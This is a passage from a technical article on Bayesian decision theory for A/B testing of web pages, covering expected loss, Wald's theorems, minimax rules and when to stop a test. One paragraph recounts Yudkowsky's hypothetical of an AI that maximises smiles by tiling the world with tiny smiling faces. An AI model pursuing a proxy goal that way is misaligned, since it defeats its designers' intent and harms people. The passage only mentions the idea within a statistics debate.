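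The company has 20,000 visitors a week. If it sends them all to B, it expects to lose about one and a half orders a week from the chance that A is better. If it sends them all to A, it expects to lose about 100 from the chance that B is better. The Bayes action is to switch to B, although the significance test on the same counts did not reject the null hypothesis. The expected loss of B is so small because B has only a 6% chance of being worse, and if it is worse, it is probably only slightly worse, by about 0.13 points on average.

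The other priors give the same answer:

| Prior | Chance that B is worse | Expected loss of choosing B (points) | Expected loss of choosing A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6% | 0.0076 | 0.51 |
| Sceptical | 14% | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Half the probability on an exact tie | 8% | 0.0086 | 0.14 |

The two expected losses differ by the posterior mean, so the company should choose B whenever that mean is above zero. A sceptical prior centred on zero pulls the estimate towards zero but never changes its sign. Analysts who disagree strongly about how good B is can therefore agree on what to do, as long as switching is free.

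With these symmetrical posteriors, minimizing the probability of being wrong would also have led to B. When the posterior is lopsided, that rule can lead to the worse action. Suppose a new payment form has a 90% chance of raising conversions by 0.1 points and a 10% chance of failing on some phones, which would lower them by 2 points. The new form is probably better, but the expected loss of adopting it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points for keeping the old one. The company should keep the old form or test the new one on more phones.

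### The Neyman–Pearson rule with costs attached

Neyman and Pearson's most powerful test turns out to be a Bayes action too. Take two exact hypotheses, δ = 0 with prior probability π0 and δ = 0.5 points with prior probability π1. Let f0 and f1 be the probabilities of the observed data under each. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probabilities are π0 × f0 and π1 × f1, both divided by the same total. That total cancels when the analyst compares the two expected losses, so acting is better when K2 × π1 × f1 is larger than K1 × π0 × f0, or

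f1 ÷ f0 > (K1 × π0) ÷ (K2 × π1)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which Neyman and Pearson used to rank the possible results. A Bayesian uses the same ranking, but with a cut-off that depends on the prior and the losses. TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* derives this rule in the same way. In the earlier medical example, where one patient in a hundred is sick, the right side is 99 × K1 ÷ K2. Setting it equal to the likelihood ratio of 47.5 gives the break-even point of "about twice the harm".

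Always picking the action with the smallest expected loss is also the best policy for a company to adopt before seeing any data, because it gives the smallest average loss under the company's prior. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) writes the average loss of a test as π0 × K1 × α + π1 × K2 × β, where β is the chance of a miss, and finds that a likelihood-ratio cut-off of this kind minimizes it.

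Someone who uses α = 0.05 without thinking about costs can work backwards to find the ratio of costs that would justify it. If the gain under the alternative is d standard errors, the likelihood ratio at a given z is exp(d × z − d²/2). In the planned three-week test, d is 2.80, so a result that just reaches z = 1.96 has a likelihood ratio of 4.8. With even prior odds, this cut-off suits a company for which a false positive is 4.8 times as bad as a miss. If 70% of the company's changes have no effect, the cut-off is right when a false positive is about twice as bad as a miss.

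A well-known proposal would lower the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, in the hope that more findings would replicate. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects that its proponents did not work out how many real effects researchers would miss as a result. In the three-week test, the share of half-point gains missed would rise from 20% to 50%. The new cut-off has a likelihood ratio of about 51, so with even prior odds it would suit a company that considered a false positive 51 times as bad as a miss.

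The same α also implies different relative losses as the sample grows. With four times as many visitors, d doubles to 5.6, and a result at z = 1.96 is about 110 times as probable under no difference as under a half-point gain. With even prior odds, rejecting at z = 1.96 then makes sense only if a miss is at least about 110 times as bad as a false positive. Few people would change their minds about which error is worse because a test ran longer, which is another reason to lower α in large samples.

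A manager who hears only the verdict can still use it. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, shows that a rejection has a Bayes factor of power divided by α, and a failure to reject has one of β divided by 1 − α. For the planned test, a rejection would multiply the odds of a half-point gain by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. But the one-week test had only 35% power and did not reject, so its verdict multiplies those odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.7. The full counts multiply them by 3.5. Because the verdict leaves out information that the decision needed, a manager who hears only the verdict should become slightly more doubtful about a half-point gain, while one who sees the counts should become more hopeful.

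### What Wald proved about sensible rules

A Bayesian computes expected loss with the observed data held fixed. A frequentist instead averages a rule's loss over the data that might have occurred. This average, as a function of the true δ, is the rule's risk function.

The table compares three rules the company could apply to one week of data. The loss is the conversion rate given up, and risks are in percentage points.

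| True δ | Choose the page with more conversions | Switch to B only if z is above 1.96 | Always keep A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.053 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.181 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.323 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.112 | 1.0 |
| Average over the sceptical prior | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

None of these rules beats another for every value of δ, but some rules are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better. One example is the rule of switching to B whenever a twenty-sided die lands on one. A one-sided significance test with α = 0.05 switches less often than the die rule when B is worse and more often when B is better, so its risk is lower at every value of δ except zero, where both risks are zero. Statisticians say that the test dominates the die rule. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

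In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved complete class theorems, which show that, under certain conditions, only Bayes rules are worth considering. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by one inside.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when δ has only two possible values, say −0.2 and 0.5. Each rule then has two risks, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. The company can also toss a coin, fair or weighted, to choose between two rules, which gives every point on the straight line between them. The set of all achievable points therefore has no dents in its edge. An admissible rule must lie on the lower-left part of the edge, since otherwise another rule would have a smaller risk for one value of δ and no larger risk for the other. Because the edge has no dents, a straight line can touch the set at that point with the whole set on one side. The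 slope of the line gives a weight to each value of δ, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a prior. No other rule has a smaller average risk under that prior, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes how far this extends. With finitely many parameter values and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each value some probability. With infinitely many values, every admissible rule is still Bayes if the parameter space is compact (for ordinary numbers, closed and bounded) and the risk functions are continuous. The company's problem meets both conditions because the two conversion rates lie between 0 and 100% and the risks change smoothly with them.

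The link breaks when the parameter can be any number. The sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution, but it isn't the Bayes estimate for any genuine prior. It corresponds to a flat prior over the whole number line, whose total probability is infinite. Flat priors can also give inadmissible rules. Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more normal means together, another method dominates the sample averages. Duanmu and Roy restore much of the link by allowing priors that contain infinitely small probabilities, but their mathematical result is little help to a person choosing a prior.

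The theorem means that any admissible rule the company uses matches what a Bayesian would do with some prior. Switching only if z is above 1.96 is what a Bayesian would do with a normal prior centred on −0.56 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone with that prior is 97% sure before the test starts that B is worse. The same rule could also come from the sceptical prior and a switching cost of 0.29 points, or about 59 orders a week. A manager who accepts neither set of assumptions has a reason to drop the rule.

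This is a good argument for checking a rule by asking what beliefs and losses would justify it, but a much weaker argument for being a Bayesian. Always keeping A is also admissible, even though it ignores the data, because no other rule has zero risk whenever B is worse. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, an essay on an online forum, makes this point about estimates that never change, and adds that the proof doesn't require the prior to be anybody's belief. Many frequentists use a Bayes rule purely because its risk function looks good.

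### Average case or worst case

Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* takes the same objection further. He compares Bayes rules to local optima, peaks that small steps can't improve on but that may be far below the highest one. The complete class theorem identifies all the peaks but doesn't help choose among them. Steinhardt would prefer a rule slightly below a high peak to one at the top of a low peak.

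A Bayesian averages each rule's risk function over a prior and picks the rule with the lowest average. The main frequentist alternative is to pick the rule with the lowest maximum risk, called a minimax rule. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, analyzed statistical decisions using the theory of two-person zero-sum games. The statistician picks a rule, and the other player, Nature, picks the parameter as if trying to cause the greatest loss.

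A company that trusts no prior and prepares for the worst case should still switch to B. Choosing the page with more conversions has its highest risk, 0.054 points, when the pages truly differ by about 0.24 points. Waiting for z to pass 1.96 can lose as much as 0.32 points on average. According to Hult's lecture notes on decision theory, a rule is minimax, meaning that no other rule has a better worst case, if it is Bayes for some prior and its risk is nowhere higher than its average under that prior. Choosing the leading page meets this condition for a prior that gives half its probability to δ = 0.24 and half to δ = −0.24, since it is Bayes for this prior and has the same risk of 0.054 at both values.

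The 5% test reappears when each type of mistake has a fixed loss. *Frequentist size of Bayesian inequality tests* (Kaplan and Zhuo, 2016) uses a loss of 0.95 for a false positive and 0.05 for a miss, again a ratio of 19 to 1. Minimizing the average loss over the posterior means rejecting the null hypothesis when its probability is at most 5%.

Suppose the company guards against the worst case instead, with the null hypothesis that B is no better. If the false positive rate is α, the worst false positive risk is 0.95 × α. The risk of a miss is highest when B is only slightly better, because the test then rejects the null hardly more often than when the pages are equal. That risk is 0.05 × (1 − α). The larger of the two risks is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = 0.05. So the 5% test protects against missing a gain too small to matter, because that miss carries the same loss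 as missing a large gain. Stucchio's complaint about treating all errors as equal therefore applies to this test.

With a flat prior and this one-sided null hypothesis, the averaged rule and the worst-case rule are the same. They can differ when the null hypothesis includes even a somewhat smaller share of the possible values. Suppose the company tests B on phones and on computers, with different visitors, and the null hypothesis is that B is no better on either. With flat priors, the posterior probability of this hypothesis is the product of two one-sided p-values. If the pages are equally good on both devices, that product is 0.05 or less in about 20% of experiments. This is partly because the flat priors give the null hypothesis a prior probability of only one quarter. Kaplan and Zhuo recommend considering both analyses when they differ.

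Steinhardt's strongest example of a worst-case guarantee needs no probability model. Someone bets on a series of horse races after seeing what many advisers recommend. The bettor gives each adviser a weight, follows them in proportion to their weights and reduces the weights of those who lose. In the standard version, if no race can cost more than $1, the bettor's average loss per race exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(ln n ÷ 2T), where n is the number of advisers and T is the number of races. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the bound is about three cents. It holds even if someone fixes the races to hurt the bettor.

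If every adviser is bad, the bettor is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best of them. Steinhardt accepts this, and thinks the purpose of statistics is to find the best of the ideas people have supplied. He also notes that with a logarithmic loss, as in Bernardo's scoring rule, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian updating.

In the comments, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge and was never meant to be a toolbox of methods. He said that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. In his view, a theory that allows Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. He also objected that statements such as frequentist confidence intervals can't be used to make decisions unless they can be converted into credences. Steinhardt answered that minimax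 gives a complete decision rule, so it can be used to choose actions directly.

Steinhardt's argument about actions is stronger, because the company can follow the minimax rule without stating a credence. Yudkowsky's claim about explanations is harder to assess. The minimax rule in the example does have an explanation, since it is the Bayes rule for a prior with half its weight at 0.24 and half at −0.24. But nobody believes that prior, and someone who chose the rule for its worst-case performance learns little from that explanation.

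Yudkowsky also doubted that guarantees based on past performance would hold when circumstances change. He imagined an AI that maximises smiles by making people happy for years, until it can cover the world with tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt suggested letting such a system ask its programmers, at a small fixed penalty, but admitted that this was only a sketch. He added that no method works without assumptions, and that a Bayesian deals with the disaster only by giving it a low prior probability.

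The guarantee in the betting example limits the average loss over many rounds, and it requires a cap on the loss in any one round. That suits a company that tests a new page every month and can tolerate a few bad ones. It is much less useful to someone facing a single decision that could be ruinous, because they would have no later rounds in which to recover.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

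An analyst can do all of this correctly and still recommend the wrong action if the loss function leaves something out. Entropic Thoughts' *Frequentism And False Dichotomies* gives the example of a company that offers two variants of a product and wants to drop one. Dropping the worse variant would upset some customers but save enough maintenance to leave a profit of $12,000 a month. Dropping a variant that isn't worse would lose $18,000 a month. The analyst is 77% sure that variant A is better, so dropping B has an expected profit of 0.77 × 12,000 − 0.23 × 18,000 = $5,100 a month. If the analyst had left out the maintenance saving, dropping B would have seemed only to upset customers, and the company would have kept both variants.

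In the same example, a significance test at the 10% level doesn't reject the null hypothesis, so the frequentist keeps both variants and misses out on the profit. The essay concludes that a Bayesian would crush a frequentist in competition. But the frequentist in the example chose 10% without considering the stakes, which Neyman had told people not to do. With these stakes, the break-even probability is only 18,000 ÷ 30,000, or 0.6.

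The loss function for the two web pages also left out maintenance. If B takes more work to run than A, the company should switch only if the expected gain is larger than the cost of that work. The sceptic expects a gain of 0.24 points, or about 48 orders a week, and the analyst with the flat prior expects 100. If the extra work costs as much as the company earns from 70 orders a week, the sceptic would keep A and the other analyst would switch to B, so the choice of prior matters again. With a one-off cost, the decision also depends on how long the page will be used. If building B properly costs the equivalent of 1,000 orders, the sceptic expects to recover it in 21 weeks, which is too long if the next redesign is due in ten.

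An omission from a loss function is sometimes easy to spot because the answer is absurd. Hult describes an estimation problem in which guesses below the true value have a loss of 1 and guesses above it have no loss. A higher guess is always safer, so there is no best one. A company that counted the cost of running out of server capacity, but not the cost of the servers, would have the same problem. Most omissions are harder to spot because they give a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

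The company's staff may also disagree about the losses. A designer may think that a wrong switch is three times as bad as a missed improvement, and a finance director may think it is ten times as bad. With a probability of 0.86, the designer should switch and the finance director should not, and more arithmetic won't settle the disagreement. It is sharper when different people bear the two losses, as with patients and manufacturers in drug approval. Reporting the break-even ratio of about six would be more useful than averaging the two ratios, which would produce a number that neither person accepts. Each person can then see whether their own ratio is above or below six, and they can argue about that. They can also settle the losses later, since *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) shows that a Bayesian can minimise expected loss even when the loss function arrives after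 the data.

Even when everyone agrees, a recommendation can depend on an input that nobody knows precisely. To check this, the analyst should change one input at a time until the Bayes action changes, then judge whether that value is plausible. Under the original loss function, with no cost of switching, the recommendation to choose B is very stable. Widening or narrowing a prior centred on zero never changes it. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 would change it only if centred below −0.45 points, which means expecting B to be nearly half a point worse. B would also still be ahead without the 20 orders that looked like duplicates, so removing them doesn't change the recommendation.

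With a cost of switching, the analyst should vary the prior and the cost together. For the prior, this is a sensitivity analysis like the one for EOLIA, or what Ritmeester calls robust Bayesian analysis. For normal priors centred on zero, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the prior (points) | Expected gain from B (points) | Highest weekly cost at which switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 9 orders |
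| 0.3 | 0.24 | 48 orders |
| Flat prior | 0.50 | 100 orders |

If running B costs the equivalent of five orders a week, all three analysts should switch, and if it costs 150, none should. If the cost is between 9 and 100 orders, the decision depends on the analyst's prior.

A change in the recommended action matters little near the break-even point, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss there. A small change in the inputs is more worrying when it makes the recommended action look much worse than the alternative. At a cost of 60 orders a week, the sceptic expects to lose 12 orders a week by switching, while the analyst with the flat prior expects to gain 40. The company could run the comparison for longer, but it might be cheaper to look up what its earlier redesigns achieved or ask the engineers whether 60 is right.

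## Deciding when to stop collecting data

Running the comparison longer makes a wrong choice less likely, but it also keeps half the visitors on what is probably the worse page. A loss function measures both effects in lost orders, so the company can compare them.

### Stopping once a mistake would be cheap

Stucchio's paper for the web-testing tool VWO, made by the company Wingify, also turns expected loss into a stopping rule. The user first picks a tolerance, written ε, which is the expected loss below which they are content to stop and choose. In an earlier blog post, Stucchio called it the "threshold of caring". The test then runs as follows:

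1. Show page A or page B to each visitor at random.
2. From time to time, update the posterior for each page with the counts so far.
3. Calculate the expected loss of choosing A and of choosing B.
4. If the smaller of the two is below ε, stop and choose that page. Otherwise, return to step 1.

After the first week, the expected loss from choosing B was 0.0076 percentage points with the flat prior and 0.015 with the sceptical one. Both analysts would stop and choose B if their tolerance were 0.02 points, but with a tolerance of 0.01 the sceptic would keep collecting data.

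The rule is faster than a significance test mainly because it doesn't require proof that the pages differ. In an article for VWO, Stucchio compares choosing a web page to trading stocks. If a blue page has a 50% chance of converting 10% better than a red one and a 50% chance of converting equally well, a scientist should wait before publishing, but a business should switch to blue immediately because it might gain and can't lose. The rule produces more false positives, though he expects them to do little harm.

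The algorithm uses ε to limit the loss averaged over all cases, including those in which the choice is right and nothing is lost. Stucchio instead describes ε as the lift a user would expect to lose if the choice is wrong. For page B, the average over all cases is 0.0076 points, while the average loss if B really is worse is about 0.13 points. A manager who sets ε at 0.04 because a difference of 0.04 points is too small to care about may therefore make mistakes several times that size, although they will be rare enough to keep the average below ε.

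### The slowest case: a dead heat

The expected loss falls quickly when one page has a clear lead, so the test runs longest when the observed conversion rates stay equal. The posterior for δ then has a mean of zero, and the earlier formula for expected loss reduces to the posterior standard deviation divided by √(2π).

If both pages convert at a rate p and each has had n visitors, the standard deviation with a flat prior is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The expected loss of either page is therefore

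√(p(1 − p) ÷ πn)

Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the number of visitors each page needs:

n = p(1 − p) ÷ (πε²)

At a conversion rate of 5%, this is about (0.123/ε)², with ε written as a fraction, so that 0.04 percentage points is 0.0004.

| Tolerance (percentage points) | Visitors per page in a dead heat | Weeks at 10,000 visitors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 94,500 | 9.5 |
| 0.02 | 378,000 | 38 |
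| 0.01 | 1.5 million | 151 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of visitors needed. Stucchio's own worst-case formula gives four times as many visitors as this one because he simplifies the calculation by replacing the loss with the absolute difference between the pages. When the pages are tied, that difference is on average twice the loss, and the number of visitors needed grows with its square.

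Few tests take this long, even when the pages are equally good, because chance usually puts one of them ahead. When one page leads by one standard error, the expected loss is about a fifth of what it would be if the results were tied. With a flat prior, the half-point lead in the company's first week was enough to meet all three tolerances.

A sceptical prior shortens the wait a little. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 points carries as much information as about 10,600 visitors per page, so it saves roughly a week whatever the tolerance. If the standard deviation were 0.1 points, the expected loss from choosing either page would be just under 0.04 points before the first visitor arrived. An analyst who tolerates a loss of 0.04 points wouldn't run the test at all, because someone who is sure that the pages barely differ has little to gain from finding out which is better.

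### Speed and certainty in VWO's settings

When VWO introduced its Bayesian system, it let users trade speed for certainty by choosing among three modes, which the agency Ometrics described on its blog. "Quick learnings" was for headlines and other tests that didn't directly affect revenue, "Balanced" was the default, and "High certainty" was for tests where a wrong choice would be expensive.

For older accounts and campaigns, the tool calculates the tolerance automatically. According to a help page from VWO, it uses the first week's data and sets the tolerance at 0.1% of the current conversion rate for revenue goals and 0.75% for other goals. If a page converts at 5%, a tolerance of 0.75% of that rate is 0.0375 percentage points. The tool also requires a 95% probability that the new page beats the old one before it recommends a switch.

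That extra condition delays the decision in this example. With a flat prior, page B's expected loss after one week is only a fifth of the tolerance, but its probability of being better is 94.4%, just short of the required 95%, so the tool would not yet recommend it. By adding this requirement, VWO brought back the measure that Stucchio had criticised.

Later settings look more like the plan for a Neyman–Pearson test. Wingify's *Understanding Statistical Configuration* lists four that users can change for each metric:

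- The minimum detectable effect is the smallest improvement the test should be able to find. A larger one makes the test shorter.
- The region of practical equivalence is the range of differences the user considers negligible. Wingify's *Estimating Your Campaign Duration and Sample Size* explains that widening it eliminates poor pages sooner but makes real winners take longer to confirm.
- The false positive rate is 10% by default. A lower rate requires more visitors.
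- Power is 80% by default, and raising it also requires more visitors.

In an announcement, VWO suggests more power for pricing tests and less for minor design changes, and offers a "fixed horizon" mode that gives no result until the planned sample is complete. According to VWO's *Rigor You Can Read* (2026), by July 2026 the tool was using a variant of group sequential testing, a frequentist method for checking a test several times while limiting false positives. Users can get results in Bayesian or frequentist terms, and both include the same correction.

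These settings let users choose how careful to be, but none of them accounts for how many people will see the page afterwards or how much an order is worth. Users have to translate those figures into error rates themselves.

### What another week is worth

A tolerance can instead be based on costs. Suppose the analyst with the flat prior has the first week's counts and is deciding whether to test for another week. If the company stops, every visitor sees B. If it continues, 10,000 of next week's visitors see A. The expected difference is 0.50 points, so continuing would lose about 50 orders.

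In return, the company may discover that A is better. At best, more testing would reveal δ exactly and remove the whole expected loss of choosing B. Decision theorists call the value of removing that loss the expected value of perfect information, and it equals the expected loss per visitor multiplied by the number of future visitors.

If 500,000 more people will see the page before the next redesign, perfect information is worth 0.0076% of 500,000, or about 38 orders. Another week of testing costs the equivalent of 50 orders, more than even perfect information is worth, so the company should stop. If 10 million people will see the page, perfect information is worth about 760 orders, and more testing may be worth the cost.

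The tolerance is the number of orders lost by testing for another week, divided by the number of future visitors. It is 50 ÷ 500,000, or 0.01 percentage points, for the smaller audience and 0.0005 points for the larger one. The tolerance is smaller when the pages seem closer, because another week of testing then loses fewer orders.

A real week of data is worth less than perfect information, so this calculation can justify stopping but not continuing. To justify continuing, the analyst has to work out how far the posterior mean is likely to move. One more week would halve the posterior variance, so the shift in the posterior mean would have a standard deviation of 0.315 ÷ √2, or 0.223 points. The extra data are useful only if they change the decision by pushing the mean below zero, which has a probability of just over 1%. Replacing 0.315 with 0.223 in the formula for expected loss gives the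 value of the extra data, about 0.001 points per future visitor.

For 10 million future visitors, ignoring the small share who would take part in the test, the results are:

| Extra weeks of testing | Value of the information (orders) | Expected cost (orders) | Net gain (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 50 | 47 |
| 2 | 257 | 100 | 157 |
| 4 | 434 | 200 | 234 |
| 8 | 571 | 400 | 171 |

The company should therefore test for about another month. It can do slightly better than the table shows by checking the counts each week and stopping early if B's lead grows.

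With 500,000 future visitors, the sceptic should stop too, though the case is less obvious. Another week of testing would lose only 24 orders, because the sceptic expects a smaller difference between the pages, and perfect information is worth about 75. But a week of real data is worth only about 6 orders.

### Wald's test and the cost of an observation

The theory behind these calculations began in the 1940s with a frequentist method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the data after every observation and still controls both error rates. It compares two exact hypotheses, such as no difference and a half-point gain for B.

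The analyst updates the likelihood ratio, here for the half-point gain against no difference, as the data arrive. The test stops in favour of the gain when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, and in favour of no difference when it falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the false positive rate and 1 − β is the power. With a false positive rate of 5% and 80% power, these boundaries are 16 and about 0.21. The documentation for another web-testing tool, Keak's *Statistical significance*, gives the same boundaries in logarithmic form.

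Every sequence of data that ends at the upper boundary is about 16 times as probable under the half-point gain as under no difference. The total probability of ending there is therefore also about 16 times as large under the gain (80% compared with 5%). The same reasoning gives the lower boundary.

The company's first week gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so Wald's test would continue. If the two pages kept converting at their first-week rates, the ratio would be about 12 after two weeks and would pass 16 early in the third week.

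On average, the sequential test needs many fewer visitors than a test with a fixed sample size. A one-sided fixed test with the same error rates would need about 24,600 visitors per page. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 15,200 if B is half a point better and 10,700 if the pages are equal. The average is highest, at about 17,200, if B is a quarter of a point better, halfway between the hypotheses. However, a single sequential test can run for much longer than the fixed one.

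In 1949, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick studied the same kind of problem with a cost for each observation. At each step, the decision maker compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss, including observation costs, from taking another observation and acting optimally afterwards. With two exact hypotheses and a constant cost per observation, the best policy is to continue while the posterior probability of one hypothesis lies between two fixed limits. This is Wald's test with limits determined by the prior, the losses and the cost of data instead of by chosen error rates.

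The limits stay fixed because money already spent doesn't change the value of the next observation. Two tests with the same posterior probability are in the same position, even if one has taken ten times as long.

That changes when δ can take any value. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) explains the difference using work by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues. Suppose neither page is ahead after a long test. Someone who believes that one page must be better by exactly half a point will attribute the tie to bad luck and continue as if the test had just begun. Someone with a normal prior will conclude that the pages are probably almost the same and stop. The second response makes much more sense for web pages. A fixed ε only partly captures it, because the threshold doesn't account for the cost of another week of testing or how much one would learn from it.

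### Choosing the length in advance

Some companies have to fix the length of a test before it starts, for instance because they are mailing a catalogue or can't change the traffic once the test is running. In *How Long To Run an A/B Test as a Bayesian*, Pananos (2026) describes how to choose the length by simulation and credits the idea to a talk by Tyler Buffington. The analyst draws a true effect from the prior, simulates a test of a given length, applies the decision rule and records the true effect of whatever the company would have launched. Repeating this thousands of times gives the average benefit of a test of that length.

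Each extra week of testing adds less benefit than the one before. Under the company's sceptical prior, someone who knew δ exactly would gain an average of 0.12 points by choosing the better page. Choosing the leading page after one week achieves 70% of that gain, after two weeks 81%, after four weeks 89% and after eight weeks 94%. In Pananos's comparison of three rules for launching a new version, an expected-loss rule gave a higher average benefit at every sample size than requiring a 95% probability of improvement, because it launched more often.

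Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, add the cost of the test itself. A marketer has N customers, shows each of two versions to n of them, and then gives the better-performing version to everyone else. A larger n makes the final choice more reliable, but more people see the worse version during the test and fewer are left to benefit afterwards. If both versions have the same normal prior, the most profitable size is

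n = √(N/4 × r² + (¾r²)²) − ¾r²

where r is the standard deviation of individual customers' responses divided by the prior standard deviation of each version's average response.

The profit-maximising formula contains no false positive rate, because picking either of two equally good versions loses no profit if switching is free. Doubling the noise in responses quadruples the size of a conventional test but at most doubles the size of this one. The formula limits the test's size because each customer included in the test is one fewer left to benefit from the result.

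Feit and Berman estimated a prior from 2,101 past website tests, in which the average click rate was 68%, and planned a new test for a site with 100,000 visitors:

| Plan | Visitors per version | Chance of choosing the worse version | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, choose at random | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Conventional test | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |
| Profit-maximising test | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |

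The smaller test leads to the worse version almost three times as often as the conventional test, but still yields 476 more clicks. Most of the mistakes involve versions that hardly differ, and over 95,000 visitors see the chosen version after the smaller test, compared with about 63,000 after the conventional one. Feit and Berman also tried Thompson sampling, which keeps shifting visitors towards the version that seems better. It gained another 136 clicks, but is harder to build into a website.

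Feit and Berman's advertising example is more dramatic but less convincing. For a campaign with a million customers, a conventional test would need 4.8 million people in each group, which is impossible, while theirs needs only 11,391. But the published results of the experiments they used did not include how much the adverts had changed sales. They assumed that average sales with and without the advert vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $4.40 per customer. This implies that an advert costing about nine cents typically moves sales up or down by about $5. If the typical change were 19 cents, the amount needed to cover the cost of the advert, their formula would give about 135,000 people per group, which is nearly twelve times their figure but still far below 4.8 million.

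A profit-maximising test can be larger than a conventional one. For the two web pages, the sceptical prior gives an r of about 103. The best size is then about 10,200 visitors per page if the total audience is 100,000, and 29,300 if it is 500,000. For an audience of 10 million, it is about 155,000, five times the 31,200 in the company's conventional plan, which was calculated without regard to audience size. A small difference between the pages matters more when millions of people will see the chosen one. Feit and Berman found that making a test too small costs more than making it too large by the same amount, so a company that is unsure of its prior should round up.

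### Stopping without a prior

Adusumilli's rule is for a decision maker who doesn't trust any prior. It minimises the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall compared with someone who knew the better option from the start, plus the cost of the observations. It divides visitors between the pages in proportion to the standard deviations of their outcomes, so two pages that convert at similar rates get almost equal numbers. The test stops when the difference in average outcomes, multiplied by the number of observations, reaches a fixed threshold, and the company chooses the page that is ahead.

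For the web pages, this means stopping when one page leads by a certain number of orders. Suppose testing costs the equivalent of 20 orders a week in staff time and software, and 500,000 future visitors will see the chosen page. Adusumilli's formula then gives a required lead of about 56 orders. The company is 50 ahead after one week, so it should continue a little longer. The required lead grows with the cube root of the number of future visitors, so for 10 million it is about 150 orders.

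In the worst case, the rule picks the wrong option about 23% of the time. In this example, that happens when the true difference is 0.1 points, which is large enough to matter but hard to detect. If the true difference were half a point, the company would choose the wrong page only about 0.3% of the time, after an average of about 11,000 visitors per page. The rule allows frequent mistakes over small differences because collecting enough data to avoid them would cost the company more than the mistakes do.

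In that worst case, a test that can stop early needs 40% fewer observations than a fixed-size test with the same loss from wrong choices. For two exact hypotheses with error rates of 5%, the same formula gives a saving of about half, so sequential methods appeal even to people with no interest in Bayesian statistics.

The rule assumes a constant cost per observation and doesn't include orders lost during the test. It suits a study that pays each participant a fee. For a web test, where the main cost is often sending visitors to the worse page, Feit and Berman's calculation fits better if the company can defend its prior.

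### Habits, deadlines and unusual weeks

Users often pick one tolerance and apply it to everything. CXL's *Beyond “One Size Fits All” A/B Tests* criticizes this habit with significance thresholds, which agencies and testing tools sometimes set for a whole account because that is easiest for everyone. A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the conversion rate has the same weakness. VWO's 0.0375 percentage points amounts to about 190 orders if 500,000 people will see the page and 3,750 if 10 million will. A separate VWO help page says that the tolerance also depends on the test's weekly visitors, which would help if weekly traffic indicates how many people will eventually see the page. The tolerance still doesn't account for how long the company will keep the page.

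An expected-loss rule with no time limit can also run for far too long. Stucchio tested his method on simulated shops with conversion rates of 5% and 6% and sale prices of $49, $129 or $259. After 8,000 samples, 19% of the tests hadn't reached the tolerance. He counted these as choosing the worse version, so the method scored only 81%. Nearly every test that finished had picked the better version, and the score would probably have been higher if he had chosen the leader in each unfinished test.

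Expected orders alone don't set a deadline. If the two pages are tied, neither is expected to do better, so another week of testing loses no orders on average and always seems worthwhile. But while the test runs, the company can't use the page to test its next idea. Under the sceptical prior, a one-week test of a new redesign is expected to gain about 0.084 points, or 17 orders a week, so each week of delay is expected to lose about 17 orders. To set a maximum duration, Wingify suggests on its help page dividing the largest number of participants the test requires by the number who join each day. The company can then choose the leading page at the end of that period and record the remaining expected loss. If the pages were tied after three weeks, this loss would be about 0.07 points with a flat prior.

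Stopping too early is a separate risk, because the first visitors may not resemble later ones. Suppose B is 0.5 points better from Monday to Friday and 1.5 points worse at weekends. With equal traffic every day, B is slightly worse overall, but a test that starts on a Monday could meet its tolerance by Friday and lead the company to choose B. Wingify's *Understanding Minimum Test Duration* recommends waiting at least seven days, even if the tool has already flagged a page for removal. A week isn't always enough, though. Optimizely, another testing company, gives the example of a July-only promotion, whose apparent benefit may shrink or disappear in August.

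Running a test for more days doesn't always provide proportionally more information. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) separates two sources of error in tests where the same users see the same version every day. One shrinks as the days go by, but the other remains however long those users stay in the test. Counting returning customers as new visitors gives a significance test too many false positives. It also makes the expected loss look too small, so a rule that stops the test once the expected loss is small enough stops it too early.

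## Checking how often the procedure goes wrong

A company that uses the data to decide when to end a test can't rely on the error rates of a fixed-length test. It has to work out how often its own procedure, including the decision about when to stop, leads to a mistake.

### Every look is another chance of a false positive

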